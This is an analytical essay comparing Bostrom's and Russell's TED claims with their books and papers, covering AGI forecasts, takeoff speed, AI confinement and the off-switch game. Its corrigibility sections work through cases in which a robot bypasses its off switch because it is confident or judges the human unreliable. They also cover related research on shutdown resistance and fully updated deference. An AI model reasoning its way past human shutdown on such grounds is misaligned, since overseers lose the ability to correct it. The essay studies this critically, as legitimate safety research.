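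The AGI group was the largest and gave the earliest median year, 2040, which helps explain why the combined median is also 2040. The most-cited researchers said 2050. On stage, Bostrom said the range depended on "precisely which group of experts we asked". This was accurate, but it didn't indicate that the earlier date came from the people most committed to the goal. AI Impacts' summary of the survey, *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, lists the combined medians in the row for the TOP100 group, so the most-cited researchers' forecast appears ten years earlier than it was.

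Bostrom also changed what the experts were forecasting. The questionnaire defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that could do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. On stage, he said "almost any job" instead and added that this meant "real human-level". A machine could manage most professions and still fail at many jobs, so he attached the experts' dates to a harder achievement. He also left out the questionnaire's instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Because of that assumption, the experts' dates made no allowance for a war or other catastrophe that might halt research.

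The move to a live audience does not fully explain the change of definition. Müller and Bostrom avoided the term "human-level" in the questionnaire because they found the notion elusive and thought it would provoke resistance. Yet they wrote in their conclusion that experts expect AI to reach "overall human ability", probably by 2040–50. They also admitted that they should have specified what "most" professions meant.

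Respondents disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. For a 50 percent probability, the mean year was 2081, four decades after the median, because some respondents chose very distant dates. Both figures exclude the 4 percent who answered "never" to that question. When asked about a 90 percent probability, 16.5 percent answered "never". Almost 18 percent said no research method would ever contribute to the goal.

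People who think the whole idea is confused may also have been less likely to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three are too few to be sure.

In the book, Bostrom told readers to take the survey results "with some grains of salt." The combined answers gave a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would not exist by 2075, which he thought was too low even for 2100. On stage, he said that "nobody really knows." This expresses at least as much doubt, but it omits his view that the experts were overconfident.

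### "A few moments later"

Müller and Bostrom also asked respondents how likely it was that a machine that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would exist within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and within thirty. The median answers were 10 percent for two years and 75 percent for thirty. Among the most-cited researchers, the medians were 5 percent and 50 percent. Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts consider a fast takeoff improbable.

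Bostrom mentioned none of this in the talk. Two minutes after presenting the survey, he described AI reaching the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a village idiot, over many years of hard work. "And a few moments later," he said, "we are beyond Ed Witten." Listeners could easily have assumed that the experts whose dates they had just heard agreed with him. In the book, he reported the experts' answers and wrote that he thought a quick step to superintelligence was more likely than they did. Leaving out this disagreement is more serious than dropping a "probably", because the audience had no other way to learn of it.

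Bostrom gave no percentages for takeoff speed in the book. He wrote that a takeoff "will likely be explosive", and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked more likely than a slow one, though he could not rule out a slow one. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, so the range he favoured is very wide. He also acknowledged that no comparable change had ever happened so quickly. The Agricultural Revolution took centuries or millennia, and the Industrial Revolution took decades or more.

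The book's worked examples are much slower than "a few moments". One works through Bostrom's formula for the rate of improvement. Suppose that people contribute a constant effort *c*, and that a system becomes easier to improve in proportion to its own intelligence, *I*. Its growth then follows one equation before it can contribute to the work, and another once it contributes effort equal to *I*:

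before: d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*

after: d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

Bostrom chose *c* so that the system's intelligence at first doubles every 18 months. At the crossover, where the system's own effort equals everyone else's, *I* equals *c*. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months of the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable. The equation gives infinite intelligence at 18 months, though Bostrom noted that physical limits would prevent this. In another example, a project needs nine months to go from human level to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence. Both examples are moderate takeoffs, and he offered them only as illustrations.

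Even the source of the mouse-to-genius picture allows more time. In the book, Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that AI might cross the gap between a dull person and Einstein in "one month or some similarly short period". Bostrom claims less in his own caption to the picture, where he writes that building a machine as clever as the village idiot will "almost certainly" be harder and take longer than improving it until it is much smarter than any human. The caption compares two lengths of time without fixing either, so it would still be true if the first step took a century and the second took decades.

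"A few moments" was partly a joke about the many years of hard work that came before it. Bostrom also said that the picture was "probably" right and that AI was "likely" to rush past the human level. But he didn't tell the audience that the step might take years. He could have done so in about nine seconds, the time it would have taken him to say one sentence from *A Difficult Topic*, which he wrote for general readers the same year. It states that the step from human level to superintelligence "will most likely be quicker" than the step from current AI to human level.

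Some careful readers did not accept even the book's version of the argument. *Superintelligence 6*, the LessWrong reading group's post on the takeoff chapter, calls it unconvincing and one of the most controversial arguments in the book. The post breaks the argument into ten steps and identifies assumptions that Bostrom never stated. According to the post, the most disputable step is that rapid progress around the human level must either become explosive by itself or soon bring the system to the crossover.

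The crossover could be a long way off. In the post's example, Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05 percent of their time, which hardly speeds up the next improvement. A project has to produce most of what it needs for its own work before such gains build on one another.

Another objection concerns Bostrom's example of an AI that reaches human level and then becomes superintelligent by reading the Library of Congress in a few weeks. A commenter on the post asked why such an AI would not have already read most of the internet on its way to human level. Developers have since trained language models on enormous quantities of text from the start, so a later AI will have less to gain from reading.

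The speed of takeoff also affects a hedge that Bostrom kept, that a superintelligence would get what it wants "at least in some scenarios". In the book, those scenarios depend heavily on timing. He examined six technological races between the great powers, over weapons and spaceflight, and found that the nearest rival was between one month and 60 months behind the leader. A takeoff lasting days would almost certainly end before a second project began its own, whereas several projects would probably go through a takeoff together if it lasted decades. A listener who believed "a few moments later" would have good reason to expect a single dominant AI, and "in some scenarios" would understate the risk.

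### Confinement and hope

On stage, Bostrom said that people should not be confident that they can keep a superintelligent genie in its bottle forever, then made a stronger claim: "Sooner or later, it will out." He pointed out that human hackers find bugs all the time and that employees hand over their passwords to impostors. These examples are reasons to doubt confinement, but they don't show that it will eventually fail. In the book, confinement is one of several ways to limit what a machine can do, alongside giving it incentives, restricting its abilities and installing tripwires.

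The overstatement added little to Bostrom's argument. He used it to argue that a superintelligence must share people's values, so that it is safe even when it escapes. Nobody would choose to depend on a box that might fail, so the possibility of failure is reason enough to want those shared values.

He then said that he was "fairly optimistic" that researchers could solve this problem, and that solving it looked easier than building a superintelligence. The book ends much more pessimistically. In a passage reproduced in *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence*, he compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb. He wrote that people are "not ready now and will not be ready for a long time", and that the chance that everyone will have the sense to put the bomb down is almost negligible.

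The two statements are compatible because they address different questions. On stage, Bostrom was optimistic that the technical problem can be solved. He left out the pessimism he expresses at the end of the book about whether people will behave sensibly enough to find a solution in time. In *A Difficult Topic*, he combined the two kinds of judgement, writing that recent work had shown the problem to be harder than one might have supposed, but that an easy solution might still turn up.

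On stage, Bostrom also left out the survey's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe. The survey asked respondents to divide 100 percent among five possible long-term effects of high-level machine intelligence on humanity. On average, they gave 18 percent to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" and 13 percent to "on balance bad", a total of 31 percent, and 52 percent to the two good outcomes. The AGI group put catastrophe at 24 percent and the most-cited researchers at 8 percent. Bostrom wrote in the book that he thought an extremely good or extremely bad outcome somewhat more likely than a balanced one. In the talk, he said that the outcome "could be very good for humanity", but never stated the opposite possibility as directly.

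### From mouse to genius by 2026

AI abilities have not developed in the order Bostrom described. He defined mouse-level AI as something that can navigate cluttered surroundings as well as a mouse, and he put it many years before AI at the level of the village idiot. By late 2026, AI systems could write software and do advanced mathematics at an expert level, but they still found ordinary physical work difficult. In a conversation published that November by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil predicted that AI would be able to control robots folding laundry at roughly human speed in 2027 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

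A single line from mouse to genius cannot represent a machine that is an expert at mathematics but a beginner at housework. Bostrom had warned in *A Difficult Topic* that "human-level" might not make much sense for some kinds of AI, but he left this caveat out of the talk.

The timing has also differed from the picture, at least for language tasks. In the passage Bostrom quoted in the book, Yudkowsky imagined people dismissing AI as stupid because it could neither speak fluently nor write scientific papers, until it suddenly surpassed Einstein. Chatbots were writing fluent prose by the end of 2022, but four years later researchers were still arguing about when AI would surpass every human expert. According to Patel, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion achieving this before 2029 at around 20 percent, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent.

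AI has spent years within the human range in one important area, which counts against Bostrom's image of a train that rushes through "Humanville Station". It does not refute his book's account of takeoff, which begins only when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult in general ability. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, so by his forecast takeoff could still be many years away.

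AI progress could also still speed up sharply at the end. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, saw a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slowed development. Years of gradual progress followed by a rapid rise would fit the book's equations quite well, because their growth becomes explosive only after the crossover.

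### What Bostrom has said since

Bostrom has become more definite about how close advanced AI is. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, quotes him telling a London newspaper, "It's all happening now." Al-Sibai also reports that Bostrom was mostly "spitballing" when he wrote *Superintelligence*. The word is Al-Sibai's. It doesn't fit well with the book's preface, where Bostrom describes each qualifier as deliberate, but it does fit his admission there that the book was probably wrong in many places.

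Bostrom's optimism may have changed less than it seems. In *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’* (2026), the journalist Steven Levy asked him why his newer book, *Deep Utopia*, was more optimistic than *Superintelligence*, and he answered, "I call myself a fretful optimist." An older IAI interview is titled *A Frightened Optimist On The Future of Humanity*. Either label would suit his earlier statements too, since *Superintelligence* ends by comparing humanity to children with a bomb, and he later told a TED audience that the problem was solvable.

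He has moved further on timing. His 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs the risk of advanced AI against its possible benefits for people alive now. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) calls it a case for cautious acceleration and "a striking evolution in his thinking". In Levy's summary, even a small chance that AI kills everyone might be worth accepting, because advanced AI might also free people from the certainty of death.

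According to Shortform's *#2525*, a summary of his 2026 appearance on *The Joe Rogan Experience*, Bostrom suggested that a brief pause just before superintelligence could greatly improve safety, but he doubted that commercial and national rivalry would allow it. He also separated the technical problem of making AI do what its creators intend from the political question of whose values it should follow. He had raised neither point at TED, but Rogan's interviews run for hours, so he had much more time.

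## Does Russell's TED theorem match the one he proved?

Nine minutes into his TED talk, Russell told the audience that "we can actually prove a theorem" about a robot uncertain of its objective. He said that such a robot is "provably beneficial to the human", and that people are "provably better off" with it than without. The theorem he had published with three colleagues five months earlier is narrower. It shows that the robot has an incentive to let a person switch it off if the person never misjudges when to do so.

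The broader claim can also be proved from the same mathematical model in about one line, but under different conditions. Russell merged the two claims on stage and left out most of the conditions of both.

### How the off-switch game works

The game has two players, a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action, which is worth some amount *U* to the person. *U* is positive if the action would help and negative if it would do harm. Only the person knows *U*. The robot moves first and can act at once, announce its plan and wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off.

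| Robot's choice | If the person presses the switch | If the person lets it act |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | *U* |
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Pressing the switch makes no difference in the middle row, because a robot that acts at once has already bypassed the switch. Both players receive the same payoff, since the robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person. The game is therefore a small assistance game, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing them at the start.

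Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the robot's incentive to wait, Δ, as the average value of waiting minus the average value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*, and E is an average over everything the robot considers possible. The robot waits if Δ is positive.

Theorem 1 assumes a rational person, who allows the action if *U* is zero or more and otherwise presses the switch. Δ is then never negative, because the person blocks harmful actions and allows helpful ones, so the robot loses nothing by asking and may avoid a mistake. Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might help but might also do harm.

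Suppose the robot believes an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. Waiting for a rational person to decide is worth 7 on average, because the person allows the good version and stops the bad one. The incentive to wait is therefore 6, which equals the average harm the person prevents.

The theorem holds even if the robot is very confident. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9, so the robot still waits, though it now gains only 0.2.

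Russell explained this reasoning well on stage. His imaginary robot accepts that the human might switch it off, "but only if I'm doing something wrong". This clause is the rationality assumption. Russell presented it as something the robot takes for granted about people, and he didn't tell the audience that the theorem depended on it.

### What if the person makes mistakes?

Suppose instead that the person judges rightly with probability *q*, whichever version of the action the robot has proposed. The person then allows the good version with probability *q* and the bad version with probability 1 − *q*, so waiting is worth

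0.7 × *q* × 10 − 0.3 × (1 − *q*) × 20 = 13*q* − 6

Acting is still worth 1, so the robot waits only if *q* is at least 7/13, or about 0.54. The person therefore needs to be only slightly more reliable than a coin flip for the robot to wait.

| Robot's belief | Acting | Waiting for a rational person | Waiting for a fallible person | Robot waits if *q* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 (probability 0.7) or −20 (0.3) | 1 | 7 | 13*q* − 6 | 0.54 |
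| +10 (probability 0.99) or −20 (0.01) | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10.1*q* − 0.2 | 0.98 |

The more confident robot is much harder to stop. It would ignore a sensible adult who gets one in thirty such decisions wrong. This is a serious problem if its confidence is mistaken, because confidently wrong robots are the ones people most need to switch off.

Corollary 1 covers the extreme case of a robot that is certain what the action is worth. Such a robot has nothing to learn by asking, so waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. Even then, if the robot is certain that the action is good, waiting is no better than acting.

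Theorem 2 covers people who make mistakes. It assumes that the robot's beliefs about *U* form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

The term π′(*U*) measures how much more willing the person becomes to allow an action as its value rises. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first half of the formula is the benefit of consulting someone whose decisions depend on the action's value. The second half is the value that would be lost if the person overruled the robot at random. If the person decides by tossing a coin, the first half is zero and Δ is −|μ|/2, so the robot gains nothing by waiting.

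Russell told his audience that one can calculate the incentive and that it is "directly tied" to the robot's uncertainty. That accurately describes the role of σ², but he did not mention that the person's reliability appears in the same formula and can outweigh the uncertainty.

For their plots, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a fairly generous model of human error, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake:

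π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β))

A larger β means a less reliable person. With β set to 5, someone facing the action in the worked example blocks the good version about 12 percent of the time but allows the bad version less than 2 percent of the time. Waiting for this person is worth about 6.1, nearly as much as waiting for a rational one. People who are careless about large decisions or have been deceived don't fit this pattern.

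Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, analyzed the game without assuming either the bell curve or this pattern of mistakes. They found that the robot's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the person's reliability in each of those two cases. The kind of mistake can matter more than how often the person makes one. In the worked example, a person who always stops the bad action is worth waiting for even if they block the good one up to six times in seven.

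### Better off, or able to switch it off?

Russell introduced the theorem by asking whether a robot in his laboratory, which has a large red off switch on its back, would let you switch it off. He ended by claiming that people are better off with the robot, which could be true even if the robot wouldn't let you switch it off, and false even if it would.

The claim about benefit has a short proof. The robot can always switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it chooses whatever is best for the person on average, and its estimates are accurate, its choice cannot be worth less than 0 on average. The proof requires the robot to have the right aim and accurate beliefs, including about how reliable the person is, but the person doesn't have to be rational.

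A robot can be beneficial in Russell's sense even if nobody can switch it off. Suppose the person in the worked example is right only half the time. Waiting is then worth 0.5 and acting is worth 1, so the robot bypasses the switch. The person is still better off by 1 on average, but in 30 percent of cases they lose 20 and cannot prevent it.

Inaccurate beliefs are more dangerous. Suppose the robot is 99 percent sure that the action is good, when the true probability is only 30 percent. If the person is right 95 percent of the time, the robot calculates that waiting is worth about 9.4 and acting 9.7, so it acts. The true average value of acting is 3 − 14 = −11, whereas waiting would have been worth about 2. With a perfectly rational person, the same robot would have waited, and the average result would have been 3. Theorem 1's condition protects people from a robot's errors about what they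 want, but much of that protection can disappear when the person is slightly less than perfect.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, draws a similar distinction for machines that regard their goal as settled. Clark argues that a machine that correctly aims at human welfare has no reason to destroy humanity, but may still have a reason to make sure nobody ever uses the power to overrule it. Clark accepts that a machine uncertain of its goal would prefer to defer to people, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated and the people are sufficiently rational.

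By saying "without it", Russell also assumes that switching the robot off leaves people no worse off than having no robot at all. In the game, 0 is the value of a robot that has been switched off, whereas his sentence compares having the robot with having none. Being switched off and being absent are much the same for a robot that is standing still, but switching off a car on a motorway could leave the passenger far worse off than if they had never got in.

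The paper contains no theorem about benefit, so by the criteria used for these comparisons, Russell added that claim on stage. He kept the reasoning about the switch but didn't present its condition as a condition. He also limited the claim by calling the robot "a very simple example" and a first step. A listener could reasonably conclude that researchers had proved the result for simple robots and would extend it to complicated ones. But the proof also depends on a simple kind of person, however advanced the robot is.

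### The five-year-old in the car

Russell supplied the missing condition almost eight minutes later, after the applause. Chris Anderson, then the head of TED, asked whether designers could hardwire a single law into the robot, requiring it to comply if any human ever tries to switch it off. "Absolutely not," Russell said. He asked whether the audience would want a five-year-old riding to preschool in a self-driving car to be able to switch it off while it was moving. He concluded, "The more rational the person, the more willing you are to be switched off." A robot would be less willing to be switched off if the person was behaving randomly or maliciously.

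This accurately summarizes what Theorem 2 implies about the person, in words anyone can follow. The example also comes from the paper, where the passenger is an unaccompanied toddler. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They add that the same argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the problem is the toddler's limited reasoning.

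Russell therefore knew the condition and could explain it in under half a minute. But he gave it as a reason for rejecting Anderson's law and did not say that it also limited the theorem. Anyone who stopped watching at the end of the talk never heard the condition.

The child also makes the condition seem more reassuring than it is, because few people would object to a car that ignores a five-year-old. The rule that lets the car do so compares the robot's confidence with the person's reliability, whatever the person's age, so a confident enough robot would treat an adult the same way. Russell began the talk by predicting that machines will make better real-world decisions than people can. Such a machine might treat an adult's objection much as it would a five-year-old's.

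Russell gave the TED audience plenty of evidence that people are not rational. He said that people behave badly, that some are "downright nasty", and that everyone has limited powers of calculation. His example was Lee Sedol, the Go champion, whose losing moves do not show that he wanted to lose. Russell presented all this as a difficulty for machines that try to learn what people want, but he never mentioned that the same limits could lead a person to press the switch at the wrong time.

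### Did he leave it out for lack of time?

Russell could have restored the condition with a few words, such as "if the person is sensible". He often used the same short formula in slides for other researchers, which suggests that he did not leave the condition out just for a lay audience.

Russell's January 2017 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017), state as fact that the human will switch the robot off only if this leads to better outcomes. The next line is "Theorem: it's in the robot's interest to allow it". *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, his workshop presentation from the same month, uses the same formula but follows it with a diagram of the robot's uncertainty against the person's "suboptimality", which shows where the robot stops waiting. The 2019 slides, also titled *Provably Beneficial AI*, list two theorems without conditions under a drawing of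 the game: the robot has a positive incentive to allow itself to be switched off, and the robot is provably beneficial. A September 2020 lecture, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, includes only the second theorem, and the next slide lists "non-rational humans" among the ways to extend the basic theory.

Brevity alone may therefore explain the missing condition. But researchers expect a theorem on a slide to have assumptions and know where to look for them, while most people watching a TED talk would take "provably" to mean that the matter is settled.

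Brevity is a weaker explanation for the claim about benefit. Russell called this a "desired theorem" in January but spoke of it as proved in April. He may have meant a general result in January and only the simple game in April, where the short proof works. The 2019 slide fits this reading, since it lists the benefit as a separate theorem about the game. He may also have used the name of the result he hoped to prove for one he had already proved. His wording was more cautious by February 2025, when Cheng reports him arguing that the game shows it is possible to derive guarantees that "might someday underpin" provably beneficial AI.

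### What the model leaves out

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that their game was an abstract model meant to represent a range of more complex situations. They called it a "one-shot" problem, in which the robot makes one decision and the game ends. A real assistant would make thousands of decisions, and each answer it received would change its beliefs before the next one.

In the game, asking also takes none of the person's time or attention. If it did, the robot would have to subtract that loss from the value of waiting. In the worked example with a rational person, the robot would still ask as long as the loss was below 6. The confident robot would stop asking once the loss exceeded 0.2.

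Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who builds a robot for customers with varying tastes. Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to wait, but beyond a certain point it also made the robot less useful, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. They concluded that designers should represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot is difficult to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. Russell included part of this point in his TED talk when he said that a robot must have some idea of what people want in order to be useful.

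The most important limit is that, in the game, the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about the objective. The paper warns that if there are other sources, the robot may have an incentive to disable its switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself. In his TED talk, Russell said that machines will read everything the human race has ever written, and gave this as a reason for optimism, because so much of it is about people doing things and other people getting upset. This reading may well help a machine learn human values, but it also means that the machine doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem he had described five minutes earlier.

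### Learning the wrong lesson

Anderson nearly raised this problem in his other question, when he asked what would stop a superintelligent robot from reading that knowledge is better than ignorance and rewriting its own goals. Russell replied that people want the robot to learn more about their objectives, and said, "It'll only become more certain as it becomes more correct". He said its designers would build it to interpret the evidence properly, so it would understand, for example, that old books are mostly about kings, princes and elite white men.

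That answer assumes that the robot's learning method is sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when it isn't. CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. The robot is supposed to learn which from the person's instructions. But in 10 percent of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates +54 where the true value is −50.

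The faulty robot does learn from the person, but everything it could learn supports the risky action, since 2 and 54 are both more than 1. It therefore takes that action whatever the person recommends. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the robot has no reason to obey it. In 5 percent of cases, the robot has this fault and the person would lose 50. This lowers the game's average value by 2.5, which is enough to make it negative however well the person plays.

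Carey's result is consistent with the published theorems, which assume that the robot's beliefs are correct once it has taken the person's behaviour into account. Carey argued that people want an off switch mainly for when such assumptions fail. Hard-coding the robot to obey the shutdown command raised the average value of the game to 0.9, until Carey gave the robot a way to avoid the situation in which the command would work. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that would still work if programmers had made large errors elsewhere.

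The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, has made a related objection called the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that defers to people because it is uncertain has a reason to study them until it is no longer uncertain. It has then "fully updated" and no longer has a reason to defer. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the dispute with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't quite sure what that colour is. The AI has a reason to ask about the colour, but no reason to ask whether anyone wants the paperclips.

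The mathematics supports the first part of this objection. As the robot's uncertainty shrinks to zero, so does its incentive to wait for even a perfectly rational person. Russell's reply to Anderson is still good if the robot has learned correctly, because a machine that knows what people want will rarely need correcting. The disagreement is about what the switch is for. If it is there to help a robot that is learning well, the robot can safely stop relying on it once it has learned. Carey and the institute wanted a switch that would also work when the learning had gone wrong, and a robot that has learned the wrong thing may be just as certain as one that has learned correctly.

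### Results since the talk

Later work has mostly confirmed that Theorem 1 is correct and that it needs its conditions. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adapted an example from *Human Compatible* about an assistant called Rob, who can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. But her answer might be misleading, for example because Rob mishears her or because she is lying or deceiving herself. If that happens more than about 1.2 percent of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking. For any error rate above zero, Rob stops asking once he is confident enough.

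Neth also found a flaw in an analogy drawn by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They had called their reasoning "exactly analogous" to a theorem about the value of information, proved in 1967 by I. J. Good, who also wrote the "last invention" sentence. Under Good's assumptions, free information never makes a decision worse on average. That result applies if Rob hears Alice's answer and then decides for himself, but deferring to her means doing what she says. If 2 percent of her answers are misleading, Rob loses nothing by listening, because he will book the hotel whatever she says, but he does lose by promising to obey her.

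The design makes the robot uncertain about human preferences because nobody knows how to write them down correctly, and a robot that always deferred would not need them written down. If people's signals can mislead, however, whether the robot defers depends on its starting beliefs about their preferences, and Neth argues that those are presumably just as hard to get right. Russell also gives an assurance that the robot will interpret evidence correctly. But exact updating on evidence is computationally intractable in general, so real machines will at best approximate it, and Good's theorem requires a machine to be certain that it will update correctly.

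Russell helped find another gap. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, removes the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. In the paper's example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

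| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. The best arrangement overall is for the assistant to run older code without asking and wait only when the code is newer, which is worth 7/4. Here the assistant shares the person's goals and the person is perfectly rational, yet under the best policy the assistant bypasses the switch half the time.

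Garber and colleagues constructed cases in which an obvious remedy, such as giving the person more information or letting the assistant send a few more messages, makes the assistant defer less. In their model, deference is safe if the person knows everything the assistant knows or the assistant can communicate all of it. Either condition is hard to guarantee for the machines in Russell's talk, which were supposed to decide better than people partly because they would have more information.

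One recent result is more favourable to Russell's approach. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) used real machine-learning models to let the robot learn from a set of the person's choices. They confirmed that when people make mistakes, a robot in their model will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what they want, even if uncertainty alone isn't enough.

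Their later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), describes one way people can look less rational than they are. Companies often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Someone who finds the answers impossible to compare still has to choose one, and may choose the other next time. A robot would treat the reversal as a mistake. In the worked example's terms, the robot would lower its estimate of *q* and have less reason to wait, even though the person had misjudged nothing.

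Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over any task, so that no amount of success at the task could justify evading it. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi similarly makes deference a separate goal that outranks the robot's ordinary task, and proves that the robot then accepts correction even when it and the person have different information. In both designs, the robot doesn't have to be uncertain about what people want in order to obey them.

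This is close to the hardwired law that Anderson suggested and Russell called "a terrible idea". But Russell's objection about the five-year-old applies to a car that obeys anyone who reaches for the switch. A designer could avoid the problem by specifying whose instructions count, so that the car obeys the child's parents and ignores the child.

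## What changed between Russell's TED talk, book and Reith Lectures?

After his TED talk, Russell became more careful about mathematical proof and bolder about the harm AI was already doing. In the first chapter of *Human Compatible*, he made claims that went further than anything he had said on stage, but in a later chapter he explained how far researchers are from a theorem about intelligent machines in the real world. By early 2026, he was talking less about how to design safe machines and more about what companies should have to prove before they build powerful ones.

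The book was also written for a general audience, so comparing it with the talk mostly shows how Russell used 40 times as much space. Some of its material came from an earlier talk, which Russell recalls giving in November 2013 at an art gallery in south London. The audience was mostly retired people, and it seemed a good place to try out his ideas in public. He told them that success in building superintelligent AI would be the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last. He used the line again in a 2014 article written with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists. At TED he attributed the first half of it to "some people", and in 2021 "The biggest event in human history" became the title of his first Reith Lecture.

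### The three principles

At TED, Russell proposed three principles for designing machines. He reworded all of them for the book, and his later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2022) repeats the book's version.

| | TED talk | *Human Compatible* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot's only objective is to maximize the realization of "human objectives, of human values" | The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of "human preferences" |
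| 2 | The robot "does not know" what those values are | The machine is "initially uncertain" about those preferences |
| 3 | The robot learns about them "primarily by observation of human choices" | Their "ultimate source of information" is human behaviour |

In the TED talk, Russell called the first principle altruism and the second humility. He had to explain that by "values" he didn't mean "touchy-feely, goody-goody values", only whatever a person would prefer their life to be like. The book replaced "values" with "preferences", which makes that explanation unnecessary. It also replaced "choices" with "behaviour", which is broader because it includes what people say and write.

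The most important new word is "initially". It implies that the machine's uncertainty will shrink as it learns, and the off-switch mathematics shows that its incentive to let people switch it off will then shrink too. The talk's wording, "does not know", sounds permanent. Russell told Chris Anderson after the talk that the robot would become more certain, but nothing in his wording of the principle suggested this.

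Russell also corrected a small exaggeration. At TED he said that an altruistic robot has "no interest in preserving its existence whatsoever", contrary to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must protect itself. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he called Asimov's law "strictly unnecessary". The later wording is more accurate. A robot that wants only to help people still has a reason to stay out of traffic, because it can't help anyone if it's wrecked.

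### What would a theorem have to prove?

In the book's first chapter, Russell wrote that uncertainty about objectives implies that machines "will necessarily defer to humans" by asking permission, accepting correction and letting people switch them off. "Necessarily" is wrong unless the person's judgement is reliable enough. At TED he had called his robot a very simple example and a first step, so someone who read only the opening of the book would come away with a bolder claim than someone who had watched the talk.

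In chapter 8 of the book, "Provably Beneficial AI", Russell cautioned that a theorem about the real world needs axioms that are true of it. If the axioms are false, he wrote, "you've proved something about an imaginary world".

Russell accepted that a proof can still be useful if it relies on some simplifications. An engineer may assume that a steel beam is perfectly rigid, though no beam is. If the calculated forces would bend a real beam only slightly, the engineer can still trust the result. Engineers remove unrealistic assumptions until they are fairly confident in the rest, and then they test the structure. Even a successful test does not prove that the same design will work in other circumstances.

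By this standard, the off-switch theorem's assumption that the person is perfectly rational is a poor one. A small departure from it can reverse the result, as it did for the confident robot in the worked example.

Russell's other comparison was with cryptography. Even if mathematicians prove that nobody can break a code by analysing its messages, an attacker may still recover the key by timing the computer or measuring its power use. The mathematicians will have assumed that the attacker can see only the messages. Theorems about AI usually rest on a similar assumption, that the program is separate from the world it acts on. But a real machine runs on hardware that is part of that world, so it might find ways to interfere with the hardware or with the feedback that trains it.

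He then sketched the kind of theorem researchers would eventually like to prove. It would specify a machine's components, how they connect to each other and the environment, and how each one learns. From this it would follow that, with very high probability, the machine's behaviour is very close in value to the best achievable by any machine with the same physical and computing resources. The result would have to hold however intelligent the components became.

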